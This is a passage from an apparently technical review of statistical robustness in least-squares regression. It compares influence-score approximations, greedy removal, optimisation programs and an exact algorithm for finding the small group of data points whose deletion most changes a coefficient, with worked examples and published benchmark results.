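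For the two copies of (10, 10), every entry of $H_S$ is 0.476, so the eigenvalues are 0.952 and 0. The copies have the same residual and the same multiplier, so the entire effect lies along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.952. The sum of the first $q$ terms is therefore $1.905\,(1 - 0.952^q)$.

| Terms | Estimated effect | Slope it implies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.814 |
| 2 | 0.177 | 0.728 |
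| 10 | 0.735 | 0.169 |
| 14 | 0.943 | −0.038 |
| 50 | 1.739 | −0.834 |
| 100 | 1.890 | −0.986 |
| Exact | 1.905 | −1.000 |

It takes 14 terms to get the sign of the new slope right and 95 to come within 1 per cent of the effect. There is no reason to compute that many in least squares, since solving the two equations directly gives the exact answer. Higher-order terms are more useful for models without an exact formula. *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2019) develops them for such models, with computable error bounds, but leaves numerical experiments to later work.

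### A bound on the error

Subtracting the first term of the series from the exact effect leaves the error of the influence approximation:

$$\Delta_S - \sum_{i \in S} s_i = a_S^\top \left[(I - H_S)^{-1} - I\right] r_S .$$

The matrix in brackets has eigenvalues $\lambda_m/(1 - \lambda_m)$, so it multiplies a vector's length by at most the largest of these. The error is therefore at most this largest eigenvalue times the product of the lengths of $a_S$ and $r_S$.

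Finding the largest eigenvalue takes some work, but the leverages give an upper limit. The eigenvalues of $H_S$ add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which MacKinnon and colleagues use as their measure of a cluster's leverage. Since no eigenvalue is negative, the largest cannot exceed this sum. Call the sum $s$. If it is below 1,

$$\left|\Delta_S - \sum_{i \in S} s_i\right| \le \frac{s}{1 - s}\, \lVert a_S \rVert\, \lVert r_S \rVert ,$$

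where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector, the square root of its sum of squares.

For the two copies of (10, 10), $s$ is 0.952 and the factor $s/(1-s)$ is 20. The lengths multiply to 0.091, so the bound is 1.814, which equals the actual error. The bound is looser for the points (0, 6) and (2, 0) in the earlier five-point example, where deleting either point alone had no effect. Their leverages add up to 0.8 and the bound is 4.8, while the actual error is 0.857. Their influence scores add up to zero, so no bound expressed as a percentage of the estimate could have covered the error.

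The inequality can also cover every group of a given size at once. If the ten largest leverages in a data set add up to 0.05, then $s/(1-s)$ is at most 0.053 for any group of ten points.

For large groups, the bound often does not apply even though the estimate is reasonable. In a regression with ten coefficients, the leverages of a random quarter of a large data set add up to about 2.5, which is too large for the bound to apply. Yet each of the ten non-zero eigenvalues is only about 0.25, so the factor based on the largest eigenvalue is about one third. These are also the eigenvalues of the $P \times P$ matrix $(X^\top X)^{-1} X_S^\top X_S$, but computing them takes about as much work as computing the exact effect.

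When the regression has only one coefficient, $H_S$ has a single non-zero eigenvalue $s$, and the exact effect is the sum of the influence scores divided by $1 - s$. The estimate therefore has the right sign but is too small in magnitude, by a fraction $s$ of the true effect.

### Adding a second-order term

In *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, Basu, You and Feizi (2019) proposed keeping the second-order term of the expansion. They argued that adding up individual influences ignores correlations between the points in a group, which the second-order term captures through products of the points' gradients and second derivatives.

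Their method differs from the plain two-term series in one respect. As the group's weight falls, they raise the weights of the other points to keep the total constant. This does not alter the refit, but it changes the path to it and hence the Taylor approximation. For least squares, with $f = k/N$ as the fraction of the data in the group, their estimate works out as

$$\frac{(1 - 2f)\, a_S^\top r_S + a_S^\top H_S\, r_S}{(1 - f)^2} .$$

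When $f$ is close to zero, this is the sum of the first two terms of the series. For larger groups it can be much more accurate. The plain two-term sum has a relative error of $\lambda^2$ in a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$, whereas the error of this estimate is

$$\left(\frac{\lambda - f}{1 - f}\right)^2 ,$$

which vanishes when the eigenvalue equals the fraction removed. A large random group comes close to this, because deleting a fraction $f$ of the points at random removes about the same fraction of the curvature in every direction. If 60 per cent of the data go at random, the true effect is about 2.5 times the sum of the influence scores. The plain two-term sum gives 1.6 times, and the estimate of Basu and colleagues gives 2.5 times. For the two copies of (10, 10), which make up a third of the data but supply 95 per cent of the curvature, their estimate is 0.262. That improves on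 0.177 but is still far from 1.905.

Their experiments with logistic regression, a classification model, fit this pattern. They removed between 1.6 and 60 per cent of the training points and compared both approximations with retraining. On 10,000 synthetic points with five features, the second-order estimates stayed fairly close to the true effects even when they removed 60 per cent of the points at random. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, the second-order term raised the correlation with the true effects by more than 55 per cent when they removed half the training data. It made little difference for small random groups, but for coherent groups, made up of images of the same digit, it improved the correlation by at least 15 per cent at every group size.

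### Strong correlation with systematic underestimation

Before that work, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) had tested the first-order approximation on groups in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They used five data sets to train logistic regressions with a penalty on large coefficients.

| Data set | Task | Training points | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Predicting hospital readmission | 20,000 | 127 |
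| Enron | Detecting spam | 4,137 | 3,289 |
| Dogfish | Recognising objects in images | 1,800 | 2,048 |
| MNIST | Recognising handwritten digits | 55,000 | 784 |
| CDR | Finding text that says a chemical causes a disease | 24,177 | 328 |

The experiments used 1,700 groups for each data set, each containing between 0.25 and 25 per cent of the training points. Some groups were random, for comparison. The others were chosen to try to make the approximation fail, by combining points that shared values of a feature, came from the same cluster or class, or had individual influences on a test example that all had the same sign. Retraining the model without each group gave the change in a test prediction, in the loss (the model's error measure) on a test example, and in the total loss on the deleted points.

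The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, even though the errors were often large. The estimates were nearly always too small in magnitude, except for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test example. This is probably because the loss is convex, so a linear estimate from its current value overstates any decrease.

The least-squares formula explains part of this result. If $H_S$ rescaled every relevant pattern by about the same amount, the sum of influence scores would be too small by a common factor. For random groups that factor is about $1/(1 - f)$, which ranges only from 1.0025 to 1.33 over the group sizes in the experiment. Multiplying effects by such similar factors barely changes their ranking, so a high rank correlation and a consistent shortfall can occur together. The rescaling need not be this uniform for coherent groups, and Koh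 and colleagues left open why the correlation was strong for them too.

A single Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, came close to the retrained model on the data sets tested, though less so on Diabetes. Most of the influence approximation's shortfall therefore came from computing the curvature with the deleted points still included, as in least squares.

They also showed that neither regularity holds in general. On synthetic data, they found groups for which the influence estimate and the Newton step had opposite signs. The sum over eigenvalues shows how this can happen with two or more coefficients. For example, if one pattern has a score of 1 and an eigenvalue of 0.1, and another has a score of −0.6 and an eigenvalue of 0.7, the scores add up to 0.4, but the exact effect is $1.11 - 2.00 = -0.89$. In a second counterexample, each group consisted of copies of a single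 point. The estimates were all too small, but by such different factors that they did not rank the groups correctly.

The evidence for underestimation is stronger for the total loss on the deleted points themselves. Koh and colleagues proved that, apart from higher-order terms, the influence estimate of the increase in this loss cannot exceed the true increase. This explains why Giordano and colleagues' approximation to leave-one-out cross-validation was consistently below the exact value in simulations.

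### Removing a fixed number or a fixed fraction

Giordano and colleagues bound the error of the first-order approximation by a constant times $\delta^2$, where $\delta$ limits how far the change in weights can shift the average gradient and the average second derivative of the loss. Under their conditions, deleting $k$ of $N$ points shifts these averages by at most a constant times $\sqrt{k/N}$, so the error is at most a constant times $k/N$. The error therefore tends to zero whenever the removed fraction does, even if $k$ grows. The theorem does not cover every change of weights. For example, Giordano and colleagues would not expect the approximation to work when all the weight moves onto the single point with the largest gradient.

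With the two copies of (10, 10), such a guarantee ensures a small error only when there is a lot of other data. Suppose the rest of the data consists of repeated copies of the four original points, whose squared covariates average 2.5. With $M$ of these ordinary points, the relative error is $200/(200 + 2.5M)$. It is 95 per cent for the original four, 9 per cent for 800 and 1 per cent for 8,000.

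Suppose instead that the analyst repeats the whole six-point data set 1,000 times and deletes all 2,000 copies of (10, 10). Every sum in the formula grows by the same factor, so the relative error stays at 95 per cent. More data does not reduce the relative error when the group grows in proportion, because the group keeps the same share of the curvature. If the analyst deletes a random fraction $f$ of the points, the relative error levels off near $f$ as the data set grows, while the effect shrinks because the scores of randomly chosen points largely cancel. If the analyst deletes the most influential fraction instead, neither the effect nor the error shrinks.

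The leverage correction does not solve this problem. In a regression with one coefficient and 1,000 points of similar leverage, dividing each score by $1 - h_i$ raises it by about 0.1 per cent. But deleting 250 of those points changes the coefficient by a third more than the sum of their scores, because thousands of small cross-leverages add up.

Rubinstein and Hopkins measured both shortfalls in logistic regression with normally distributed features. For a random group, they proved that the gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

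$$\frac{\sqrt{kP}}{N}\left(\frac{k}{N} + \frac{P}{N}\right) .$$

The factor in front is the typical size of the group's effect. The terms in brackets are the removed fraction, $f = k/N$, and $P/N$, which in least squares is the average leverage. Correcting each score for leverage accounts for the $P/N$ term but not the $k/N$ term. They therefore propose multiplying the sum of the corrected scores by $N/(N - k)$, which equals $1/(1 - f)$, the factor Basu and colleagues had already included in their first-order term. The result is still a sum of one number per point.

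They tested the extra factor by deleting random points from 65,536 synthetic examples with 512 features and from a set of film reviews. On both datasets, the doubly corrected sum and the Newton step were substantially more accurate than the plain or leverage-corrected sums, especially for large groups. For the worst possible group of a given size, according to their theory, the leverage-corrected sum is nearly as accurate as the Newton step even without the extra factor. This result assumes that both $k$ and $P$ are much smaller than $\sqrt{N}$, and normally distributed features almost never produce a cluster of distant outliers like the two copies of (10, 10).

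## Finding the group whose removal changes the result most

The exact formula gives the effect of removing any group, but an analyst who worries that a few records produced a positive coefficient usually doesn't know which group to test. They need to find the most influential set, which is the group of a given size $k$ whose joint removal moves the quantity of interest furthest in a chosen direction (here, lowering the coefficient).

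The six-point data set from the previous sections is small enough to check every group. It contains (1, 30), (1, −30), (2, −5), (2, 0) and two copies of (10, 10), and its slope is 0.905. Deleting both copies of (10, 10) lowers the slope to −1, while deleting any of the other 14 pairs leaves it positive.

### Why trying every group fails

The exact formula makes each group quicker to evaluate but does not reduce the number of groups. Konrad and Kuschnig calculate that, at one microsecond per group, evaluating every group of ten from 100 points would take roughly 200 days, and evaluating every group of eleven would take about four and a half years.

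Moitra and Rohatgi (2023) studied the smallest number of deletions, counting partial ones, that brings a chosen coefficient to zero. They proved, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that the time any method needs to find this number grows like $N$ raised to a power proportional to the number of coefficients $P$. Their theorem does not rule out fast exact methods when $P$ is very small. Huang and colleagues extended the argument to whether removing some group within a size limit can reverse a coefficient's sign.

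Kuschnig, Zens and Crespo Cuaresma (2021), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, point out that the best group of one size need not contain the best group of a smaller size, so building a group one point at a time can miss the best one. In the six-point data set, the best single deletion is (1, 30), which lowers the slope to 0.766. The best pair excludes that point and consists of the two copies of (10, 10). The best group of three is both copies and (1, 30), which lowers the slope to −4.44.

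### Ranking the points once

If removal effects added up, the best group of $k$ would be the $k$ points with the largest individual effects. Broderick and colleagues base their method on this assumption and call it the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, or AMIP. To lower a coefficient, it works as follows:

1. Fit the regression and compute every point's influence score.
2. Select the $k$ points with the largest scores, or fewer if fewer than $k$ scores are positive.
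3. Report the sum of the selected scores as the predicted removal effect.

The approximation takes about as many operations as a single fit, on the order of $NP^2 + P^3$, plus about $N \log k$ to find the largest scores. The same steps work for other smooth models and quantities of interest. An analyst can also delete the selected group and refit once. This gives the exact change from removing that group, and the largest change from removing any group of the same size is at least as big.

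A second additive method, which Huang and colleagues call Additive One-Exact, replaces the influence scores with the exact effect of removing each point alone. In least squares it takes only slightly longer, and it always finds the single point whose removal changes the result most. Kuschnig and colleagues use it as a baseline. They also propose a variant that keeps the initial ranking but computes the exact joint effect of removing the selected group. This corrects the predicted change but not the choice of points.

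For $k = 2$ in the six-point data set, AMIP selects (1, 30) and one copy of (10, 10), the same pair that the exact single effects gave earlier. Refitting without this pair gives a slope of 0.550, so both additive methods miss the sign change.

### Greedy removal

Greedy removal recomputes the ranking after every deletion. Kuschnig and colleagues use the following procedure:

1. Compute the exact effect of removing each remaining point.
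2. Delete the point with the largest effect in the chosen direction.
3. Refit the regression without it.
4. Repeat until $k$ points have gone or no remaining point moves the coefficient in the chosen direction.

Huang and colleagues also test a version that ranks the points by influence score in each round. They estimate that the exact version takes on the order of $kNP^3$ operations, but an implementation can use far fewer by updating the residuals, multipliers and leverages after each deletion with the formulas used earlier for a pair. These updates take about $NP$ operations per round.

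Recomputing the effects helps against masking. Deleting one member of a cluster of outliers usually increases the effect of removing each of the others, so greedy removal tends to delete the rest of a cluster once it has deleted one member. In the six-point data set, however, it starts with the wrong point, (1, 30). It then deletes one copy of (10, 10), which gives the same slope of 0.550 as the additive methods. Deleting the other copy lowers the slope to −4.44, so greedy removal finds the sign change only at $k = 3$, one deletion more than necessary.

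Guarantees for greedy methods usually require diminishing returns, meaning that a point adds no more to the effect of a large group than to that of a smaller group inside it. If adding points to a group also never reduces its effect, a classical theorem guarantees that the greedy method achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible effect. Hu and colleagues suspect that removal effects do not have diminishing returns, since the second-order approximation generally does not. The two copies of (10, 10) are a counterexample to diminishing returns, since deleting one has a far larger effect once the other is gone. For $k = 2$, greedy removal achieves an effect of 0.354 out of a possible 1.905, or 19 per cent. If both copies lie at (100, 100), it achieves only 0.2 per cent of the possible effect.

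Hu and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.2 that greedy removal can succeed when cancellation makes a single ranking fail. In the set-up of their cancellation theorem, a single ranking selects both A and B, although deleting B alone raises the prediction more than deleting both. Greedy removal finds the best group of at most two points in this set-up, provided that the group contains B.

Cancellation implies that B has the largest single effect, so greedy removal deletes B first. Deleting A from the remaining data would lower the prediction, so greedy removal instead picks the point that raises the prediction most when removed along with B, or stops if no point raises it further.

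This theorem relies mostly on the assumption that B belongs to the best group. In any regression, the effects recomputed after the first deletion correctly rank every possible second point to delete. Greedy removal therefore finds the best group of at most two points whenever that group contains the best single point. Hu and colleagues note that the assumption is necessary because greedy removal cannot undo a wrong first deletion. Their example is their amplification theorem, where the best single point is a copy of B but the best group consists of copies of A. The six-point data set violates the assumption in the same way.

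### Optimisation programs

Two further methods look for the smallest amount of data whose removal brings a coefficient to zero. They use the equation that any weighted least-squares fit satisfies,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, x_i \left(y_i - x_i^\top \beta\right) = 0 .$$

One approach is to set the coefficient of interest to zero and look for weights on the data points, each between 0 and 1, that satisfy the regression's normal equations with the smallest total reduction in weight. This is hard when the weights and the other coefficients are both unknown, because the equations multiply them together. If the other coefficients are fixed, the equations are linear in the weights, and a linear program can find the weights with the smallest total reduction.

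Moitra and Rohatgi's NetApprox algorithm tries a finite net of values for the other coefficients, solves a linear program for each set of values and keeps the best result. This result gives the points fractional weights, so Huang and colleagues get a group by deleting the $k$ points with the lowest weights, and then refit. They give the number of linear programs as order $P^{P/2}$.

A line through the origin has no other coefficients to try, and the linear program can be solved by hand. The remaining weighted sum of $x_i y_i$ must equal zero, so the solution that removes the least weight takes it from the points with the largest products. In the six-point data set, the products sum to 190 and each copy of (10, 10) contributes 100. Removing a total weight of 1.9 from the two copies brings the slope to zero. Rounding up to two whole points selects both copies, which is the right answer for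 $k = 2$.

Freund and Hopkins (2023) instead gave the joint problem to the commercial solver Gurobi, which divides the possible solutions into ever smaller regions and discards regions that cannot contain the best solution. Huang and colleagues call this method FH-Gurobi and test two versions. The plain version requires every weight to be 0 or 1. The warm-started version first solves the problem with fractional weights, then uses the result as a starting point for solving it with weights of 0 or 1. If the solver returns more points than the limit allows, Huang and colleagues treat the result as a claim that no small enough group exists.

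### An exact search for one coefficient

Konrad and Kuschnig showed in June 2026 that in a regression with one coefficient and no intercept, a short series of rankings is enough to find the exact group whose removal changes the coefficient most. In this case, the exact effect of removing a group is a ratio of two sums, which their algorithm maximises using Dinkelbach's 1967 method.

Suppose an analyst asks whether deleting $k$ points can bring the slope below some value $b$. The slope of the remaining points is below $b$ exactly when

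$$\sum_{i \notin S} x_i (y_i - b x_i) < 0 .$$

For a fixed $b$, the terms in this sum simply add up. Deleting the $k$ points with the largest terms makes the sum as small as possible, so if that group does not bring the slope below $b$, no group of $k$ points does. This leads to the following algorithm:

1. Set $b$ to the full-data slope.
2. Compute $x_i(y_i - b x_i)$ for every point and select the $k$ largest.
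3. Set $b$ to the slope of the remaining points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the selection stops changing.

In the first round, the terms are the influence scores multiplied by a constant, so the algorithm makes the same selection as AMIP. For $k = 2$ in the six-point data set, it needs two more rounds.

| Round | $b$ | Term for (1, 30) | Term for each copy of (10, 10) | Selected pair | Slope after deletion |
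|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.905 | 29.1 | 9.5 | (1, 30) and one copy | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 29.4 | 45.0 | Both copies | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 31.0 | 200.0 | Both copies | −1 |

The copies overtake (1, 30) in the second round because lowering $b$ increases each point's term in proportion to $x_i^2$, which is 100 for each copy and 1 for (1, 30). The third round selects the same pair as the second, which proves that no other pair gives a lower slope.

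To check whether $k$ deletions can make the slope negative, the analyst only needs to rank the points once, with $b = 0$. The two largest products $x_i y_i$ add up to 200, which exceeds the total of 190, so deleting those two points makes the slope negative.

The table compares the slopes that each method reaches in the six-point data set.

| Method | One deletion | Two deletions | Three deletions |
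|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP, predicted | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.676 |
| Summed exact single effects, predicted | 0.766 | 0.679 | 0.592 |
| Either additive method, after a refit | 0.766 | 0.550 | −4.44 |
| Greedy removal | 0.766 | 0.550 | −4.44 |
| Exact algorithm | 0.766 | −1.00 | −4.44 |

With three deletions, every method selects the best group, but the additive predictions still have the wrong sign.

Each round of the exact algorithm takes time proportional to $N$. The slope falls in every round until the algorithm stops, and there are finitely many groups, so it always finishes. In principle it could need a huge number of rounds, but in Konrad and Kuschnig's timing tests the median was three and the maximum six. With a million points and 100,000 deletions, the median running time was under 200 milliseconds on a single processor thread. In the same time, an implementation of greedy removal handled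 10,000 points and 50 deletions.

### What the exact algorithm leaves out

Most regressions have an intercept or other covariates. Konrad and Kuschnig note in their earlier paper that an analyst can reduce such a regression to one coefficient by residualising it. The analyst regresses both the response and the covariate of interest on all the other covariates and keeps the residuals. A line through the origin fitted to these residuals has a slope equal to the original coefficient. If the intercept is the only other term, residualising just subtracts each variable's mean.

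Deleting points changes the means, or more generally the regressions that produced the residuals, but the algorithm treats the residualised data as fixed. Its answer is therefore exact for the fixed data but may not be exact for a full refit.

The difference can be large, as in the earlier five-point example, (−2, 0), (−1, −3), (0, 6), (1, −3) and (2, 0), where the slope and the means of both variables are zero. If we keep the original centring, removing (−1, −3) with either (−2, 0) or (2, 0) appears to lower the slope to −0.6, the largest reduction for any pair. A full refit gives a slope of −3 when the other point removed is (−2, 0) and −0.43 when it is (2, 0).

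In larger data sets, the fixed-data formula is close to the exact effect as long as few points are removed. In a trial with 500 households in each arm, the exact effect of deleting 15 from one arm is 1.5 per cent larger than the formula gives. If 100 are deleted, it is 12.5 per cent larger. In a two-arm trial without other covariates, the analyst can find exactly which $k$ deletions raise the refitted treatment effect most. The analyst tries each of the $k + 1$ ways of dividing the deletions between the arms, each time removing the lowest outcomes in the treatment arm and the highest in the control arm.

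The algorithm also works only when the effect is a ratio of sums. A single coefficient and predictions based on it have this form, but an endpoint of a confidence interval does not. An analyst who wants to know whether deleting a few points would make a result statistically significant therefore still needs an approximation or a different search.

### Tests with a known sign change

Huang and colleagues compared AMIP, the sum of exact single effects, greedy removal and the optimisation programs on data sets where deleting at most 1 per cent of the points can reverse a coefficient's sign. A method passed if it suggested a group within that limit and the sign reversed when the regression was refitted without that group. They ran two simulations with ten outliers each, in addition to the single-outlier experiment described earlier.

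In the first simulation, the main group has 1,000 points centred on $x = 0$, with responses equal to $-x$ plus noise. A subgroup has ten points around $x = 25$, with responses equal to $40 - x$ plus noise. The slope is about −1 within each group, but the subgroup lies so far up and to the right that the overall slope is 0.52. Deleting the subgroup changes the overall slope to −0.99.

Both additive methods selected eight of the ten outliers and two points from the main group. They predicted that removing these points would give a slope of 0.46, but a refit gave 0.28. The slope stayed positive because two outliers remained. Greedy removal, NetApprox and the warm-started FH-Gurobi all selected the ten outliers and no other points. FH-Gurobi without the warm start returned 122 points.

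In the second simulation, the main group of 1,000 points is poorly conditioned, meaning its covariate varies too little (variance 0.001) to determine a slope reliably. The responses in this group are pure noise. Ten outliers lie around $x = -1$ with responses near −9, and deleting them changes the slope from 7.40 to −1.04. The additive methods again selected a mixture of outliers and ordinary points. They predicted slopes above 6.5, but refitting without the selected points gave 5.38. Plain FH-Gurobi returned 1,001 of the 1,010 points, and the other methods found the outliers.

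Two real data sets also contained influential groups. One records gene activity in 65,539 cells from the visual cortex of mice. Huang and colleagues regressed the activity of the gene Gad1 on that of the gene Vip, whose activity was zero in 99.5 per cent of the cells. Greedy removal changed the slope from 0.536 to −0.003 by deleting 172 cells. The additive methods could delete up to 656 cells but lowered the slope only to 0.355.

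The other real data set contains house sales in Ames, Iowa. Huang and colleagues regressed the sale price on the area of the swimming pool, which is zero for nearly every house. They thinned the data to 340 houses, so that three houses made up just under 1 per cent. Deleting three particular houses changes the coefficient from 207.78 to −6.66 dollars per square foot. AMIP selected a different three and predicted a coefficient of 67.9 without them, while refitting gave 39.8. Both additive methods also failed on the unthinned data, where at most 0.2 per cent of the houses could be removed, so the thinning did not cause the failure.

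| Data set | Points | Deletions that reverse the sign | Coefficient before and after | Methods that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant subgroup | 1,010 | 10 | 0.52, −0.99 | Both additive methods, plain FH-Gurobi |
| Poorly conditioned main group | 1,010 | 10 | 7.40, −1.04 | Both additive methods, plain FH-Gurobi |
| Gene activity | 65,539 | 172 | 0.536, −0.003 | Both additive methods, both versions of FH-Gurobi |
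| Ames houses | 340 | 3 | 207.78, −6.66 | Both additive methods |

Some of these failures matter more than others. On the gene data, the warm-started FH-Gurobi chose 172 cells whose deletion lowered the slope to 0.0015. This counts as a failure because the slope stayed positive, but an analyst would hardly distinguish that slope from the −0.003 that greedy removal achieved. The additive methods failed by a wide margin in all four tests. They did succeed on measurements of rainforest shrubs, where every method found the two points whose deletion reverses a coefficient.

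The optimisation programs also took much longer. The table shows how long they and greedy removal took on the 75,000 simulated points that Huang and colleagues also used to time the additive methods.

| Method | Covariates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy removal with influence scores | 50 | 63 seconds |
| Greedy removal with exact single effects | 50 | 76 seconds |
| Plain FH-Gurobi | 50 | 4 minutes |
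| NetApprox | 50 | 60 minutes |
| Warm-started FH-Gurobi | 10 | 66 minutes |

Greedy removal is over a thousand times slower than the additive methods, but still practical for a regression of this size.

### How far to trust greedy removal

Greedy removal with exact single effects was the only method that passed every test Huang and colleagues ran on realistic data. They could make it fail only with an artificial data set, in which 1,000 points have a covariate of exactly zero and ten outliers form an extremely tight cluster. Each outlier's leverage is at most about one tenth, and its residual is tiny because the other nine keep the fitted line close to it. Removing the whole cluster leaves the slope undetermined.

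Among real data sets, the comparison includes only those in which at least one of the methods had found a small group whose removal reverses the sign. If every method missed such a group, the data set would have looked robust and been left out, so the comparison can't show how often all the methods fail on real data.

The algebra does suggest that the good results are more than luck. For a line through the origin, the terms $x_i r_i$ add up to zero over the whole data set. If a group of $c$ points has a removal effect of $\Delta$, the average term within the group is therefore

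$$\frac{S\,\Delta}{c} ,$$

where $S$ is the sum of squares of all the other points. Adding ordinary points increases $S$ and makes the group's members easier to find. In the six-point data set, $S$ is only 10 and the average term is 9.5, well below the 29.1 of (1, 30). Duplicating the four ordinary points raises $S$ to 20, and greedy removal then finds both copies of (10, 10) with its first two deletions.

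If the group makes up at most 1 per cent of the data, $S/c$ is at least 99 times the average squared covariate of the ordinary points. Greedy removal can then choose an ordinary point over one in a tight cluster only if the ordinary point's own term is extremely large or the cluster's effect is small. Larger groups are easier to miss, since $S/c$ falls as the group's share of the data grows.

Greedy removal also outperformed a single ranking in other experiments. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on concrete-strength data, measuring how removal changed predictions for held-out samples. Greedy removal had the larger average effect at every group size they tried. The comparison doesn't measure how close either method comes to finding the group with the largest possible effect.

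The exact algorithm makes it possible to measure that distance. Konrad and Kuschnig first checked the algorithm against enumeration on simulated data with up to 50 points and groups of up to three. Over more than 10,000 repetitions of each design, it always found the group whose removal changed the result most, while greedy removal sometimes missed it.

They then re-examined seven microcredit trials, including the Mexican one that Broderick and colleagues had analysed. For each trial and every group size, they looked for the group whose removal raises the estimate most and the group whose removal lowers it most. Deleting a single record reverses the sign of the estimated effect in two of the trials, and 15 deletions are enough in all seven.

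In a trial from Mongolia, greedy removal came close to the largest possible increase in the estimate at every group size, even when the households it chose differed from those in the best group. When lowering the estimate, it began to fall short at the group size where the best group changed sharply. The gap grew as more households were removed and never closed, because greedy removal could not restore households it had already deleted. In the other six trials, it often came close to the largest possible effect but did not always find the group that produced it. The same was true of most of the 30 benchmark data sets, where sharp changes in the best group usually had only a brief effect.

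The Mongolian result is consistent with the earlier tests because the two papers define success differently. Huang and colleagues ask whether a method can reverse a sign by deleting at most 1 per cent of the data. They argue that if three points out of 10,000 can change a conclusion, an analyst would be about as worried as if two could. Konrad and Kuschnig ask whether greedy removal achieves the largest possible effect at each group size, including sizes far above 1 per cent. In the six-point data set, greedy removal misses the largest possible effect at $k = 2$, but it reverses the sign if the analyst allows three deletions.

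Greedy removal is a reasonable way to look for a small group that changes a conclusion. If it finds one, refitting the regression without it proves that such a group exists. If it finds none, that is weaker evidence that no such group exists. For a single coefficient, the exact algorithm is fast enough that an analyst can run both methods and refit the regression without each group they find. If the model has other covariates, greedy removal may find the better group, because it recomputes the whole regression after each deletion while the exact algorithm holds the residualised data fixed.

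## Deciding whether an approximation can be trusted

An analyst who has searched for influential points may want to know three things: whether the predicted removal effect is accurate, whether the conclusion is fragile (deleting a small group would overturn it), and whether the group's influence is larger than chance would produce. One answer does not determine the others. In the Mexican microcredit trial, the influence score was accurate and the conclusion was fragile. In the simulation with one outlier at $(10^6, 10^6)$, the conclusion was just as fragile, but the scores did not reveal it.

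Checking the approximation's accuracy comes first, because an inaccurate estimate can hide a fragile conclusion. The checks below are ordered from quickest to most laborious, and the analyst can stop as soon as a refit overturns the conclusion. The example is the distant-subgroup simulation, which has 1,000 ordinary points and ten outliers near $x = 25$. Deleting the outliers changes the slope from 0.52 to −0.99.

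### Inspect the leverages

Plotting each point's residual against its leverage is a useful check, because a point with high leverage and a residual near zero may be an outlier that the influence score misses. Huang and colleagues found that additive methods tend to fail when some points have extreme leverage, and they recommend looking at such plots alongside any automated search. In the simulation, each outlier has a leverage of about 0.096, nearly 50 times the average.

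The largest leverage of any single point doesn't limit the error for a group. A leverage of 0.096 means that no single score is more than about 10 per cent too small, yet the ten outliers together reverse the slope. The plot also doesn't show which outliers are harmful and which are harmless.

### Add up the group's leverage

The next check is the total leverage of the points that the method selects for deletion. The closer this total is to 1, the looser the error bound for groups given earlier. In the simulation, the influence scores selected eight outliers and two ordinary points. These ten points have a total leverage of about 0.77, so the predicted effect is unreliable. For the 15 households in the microcredit trial, the total is well below 0.01.

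A low total leverage supports an additive estimate only for the proposed group. In the simulation, the ten largest leverages add up to 0.96, so an additive estimate may be badly wrong for another group of ten.

### Refit once without the group

Deleting the proposed points and refitting the regression gives their exact joint effect, but not the effect of groups the method did not propose. Huang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure when some small group would change the conclusion. The method fails "without re-run" if it predicts that no such group exists, and "with re-run" if refitting without the proposed points leaves the conclusion unchanged.

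| Predicted conclusion | Conclusion after the refit | What the analyst learns |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | The conclusion is fragile |
| Changes | Stays the same | The prediction was a false alarm for this group |
| Stays the same | Changes | The conclusion is fragile, and the prediction had missed it |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | Either no small group exists or the method missed it |

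A single refit reveals a false alarm but not a missed group, so Huang and colleagues count only missed groups as failures. The sparrow data belong in the third row because the approximation predicted that the coefficient would keep its sign, but the refit reversed it.

The size of the change is informative even when the conclusion stays the same. In the simulation, the scores predicted a slope of 0.46 and the refit gave 0.28. Both are positive, but the slope fell four times as far as predicted, a clear sign that the deleted points interact. Close agreement is weaker evidence that the approximation is reliable. In the earlier example with an outlier at (10, 10), the prediction for the top-ranked point was almost exact, but the scores did not identify the outlier that determined the sign.

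### Search again with a stronger method

Greedy removal or the exact algorithm for a single coefficient may find a group that the scores missed. In the simulation, greedy removal finds all ten outliers.

Greedy removal can still fail on real data. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) regressed house values in 506 census tracts around Boston on the share of land zoned for large lots, controlling for the crime rate. Greedy removal deleted 90 per cent of the tracts before the zoning effect disappeared, although deleting 27 per cent was enough. That 27 per cent consisted of all the tracts with any such zoning, and all had low crime rates.

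Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, constructed a pair of data sets that are even harder to tell apart. In the first, the sign of a coefficient stays the same no matter which 158 points are deleted. They made the second by slightly changing one covariate, which made the sign extremely fragile, but neither influence scores nor greedy removal revealed the difference.

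Some common designs allow an exact search with a full refit. For the two-arm trial described earlier, Freund and Hopkins (2023) prove in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* that if some $k$ deletions can reverse the sign, then some $k + 1$ deletions can too. The analyst can therefore find the smallest sufficient $k$ by binary search, which is fast even with millions of points. They give a similar algorithm for difference-in-differences regressions, which compare the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.

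### Seek a guarantee if the stakes warrant it

If deleting a group of data points reverses the sign of an estimate, the size of that group is an upper bound on the smallest number of deletions needed. Ruling out smaller groups requires a lower bound, also called a certificate. Published papers have confused the two. Eubank and Fresh, who studied incarceration in the American South, reported that at least 19 per cent of their data would have to be removed before their estimates changed sign. They had used influence scores, which give only an upper bound, and Freund and Hopkins found that removing less than 6 per cent was enough. Martinez, who studied whether autocracies overstate their economic growth, reported that about 5 per cent would have to be removed, and Freund and Hopkins found a group of about 3 per cent that was enough.

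Moitra and Rohatgi obtain a lower bound by considering every possible value of the other coefficients. They allow partial deletions, which can only reduce the number required, so the bound also holds for whole points. Their method works as follows:

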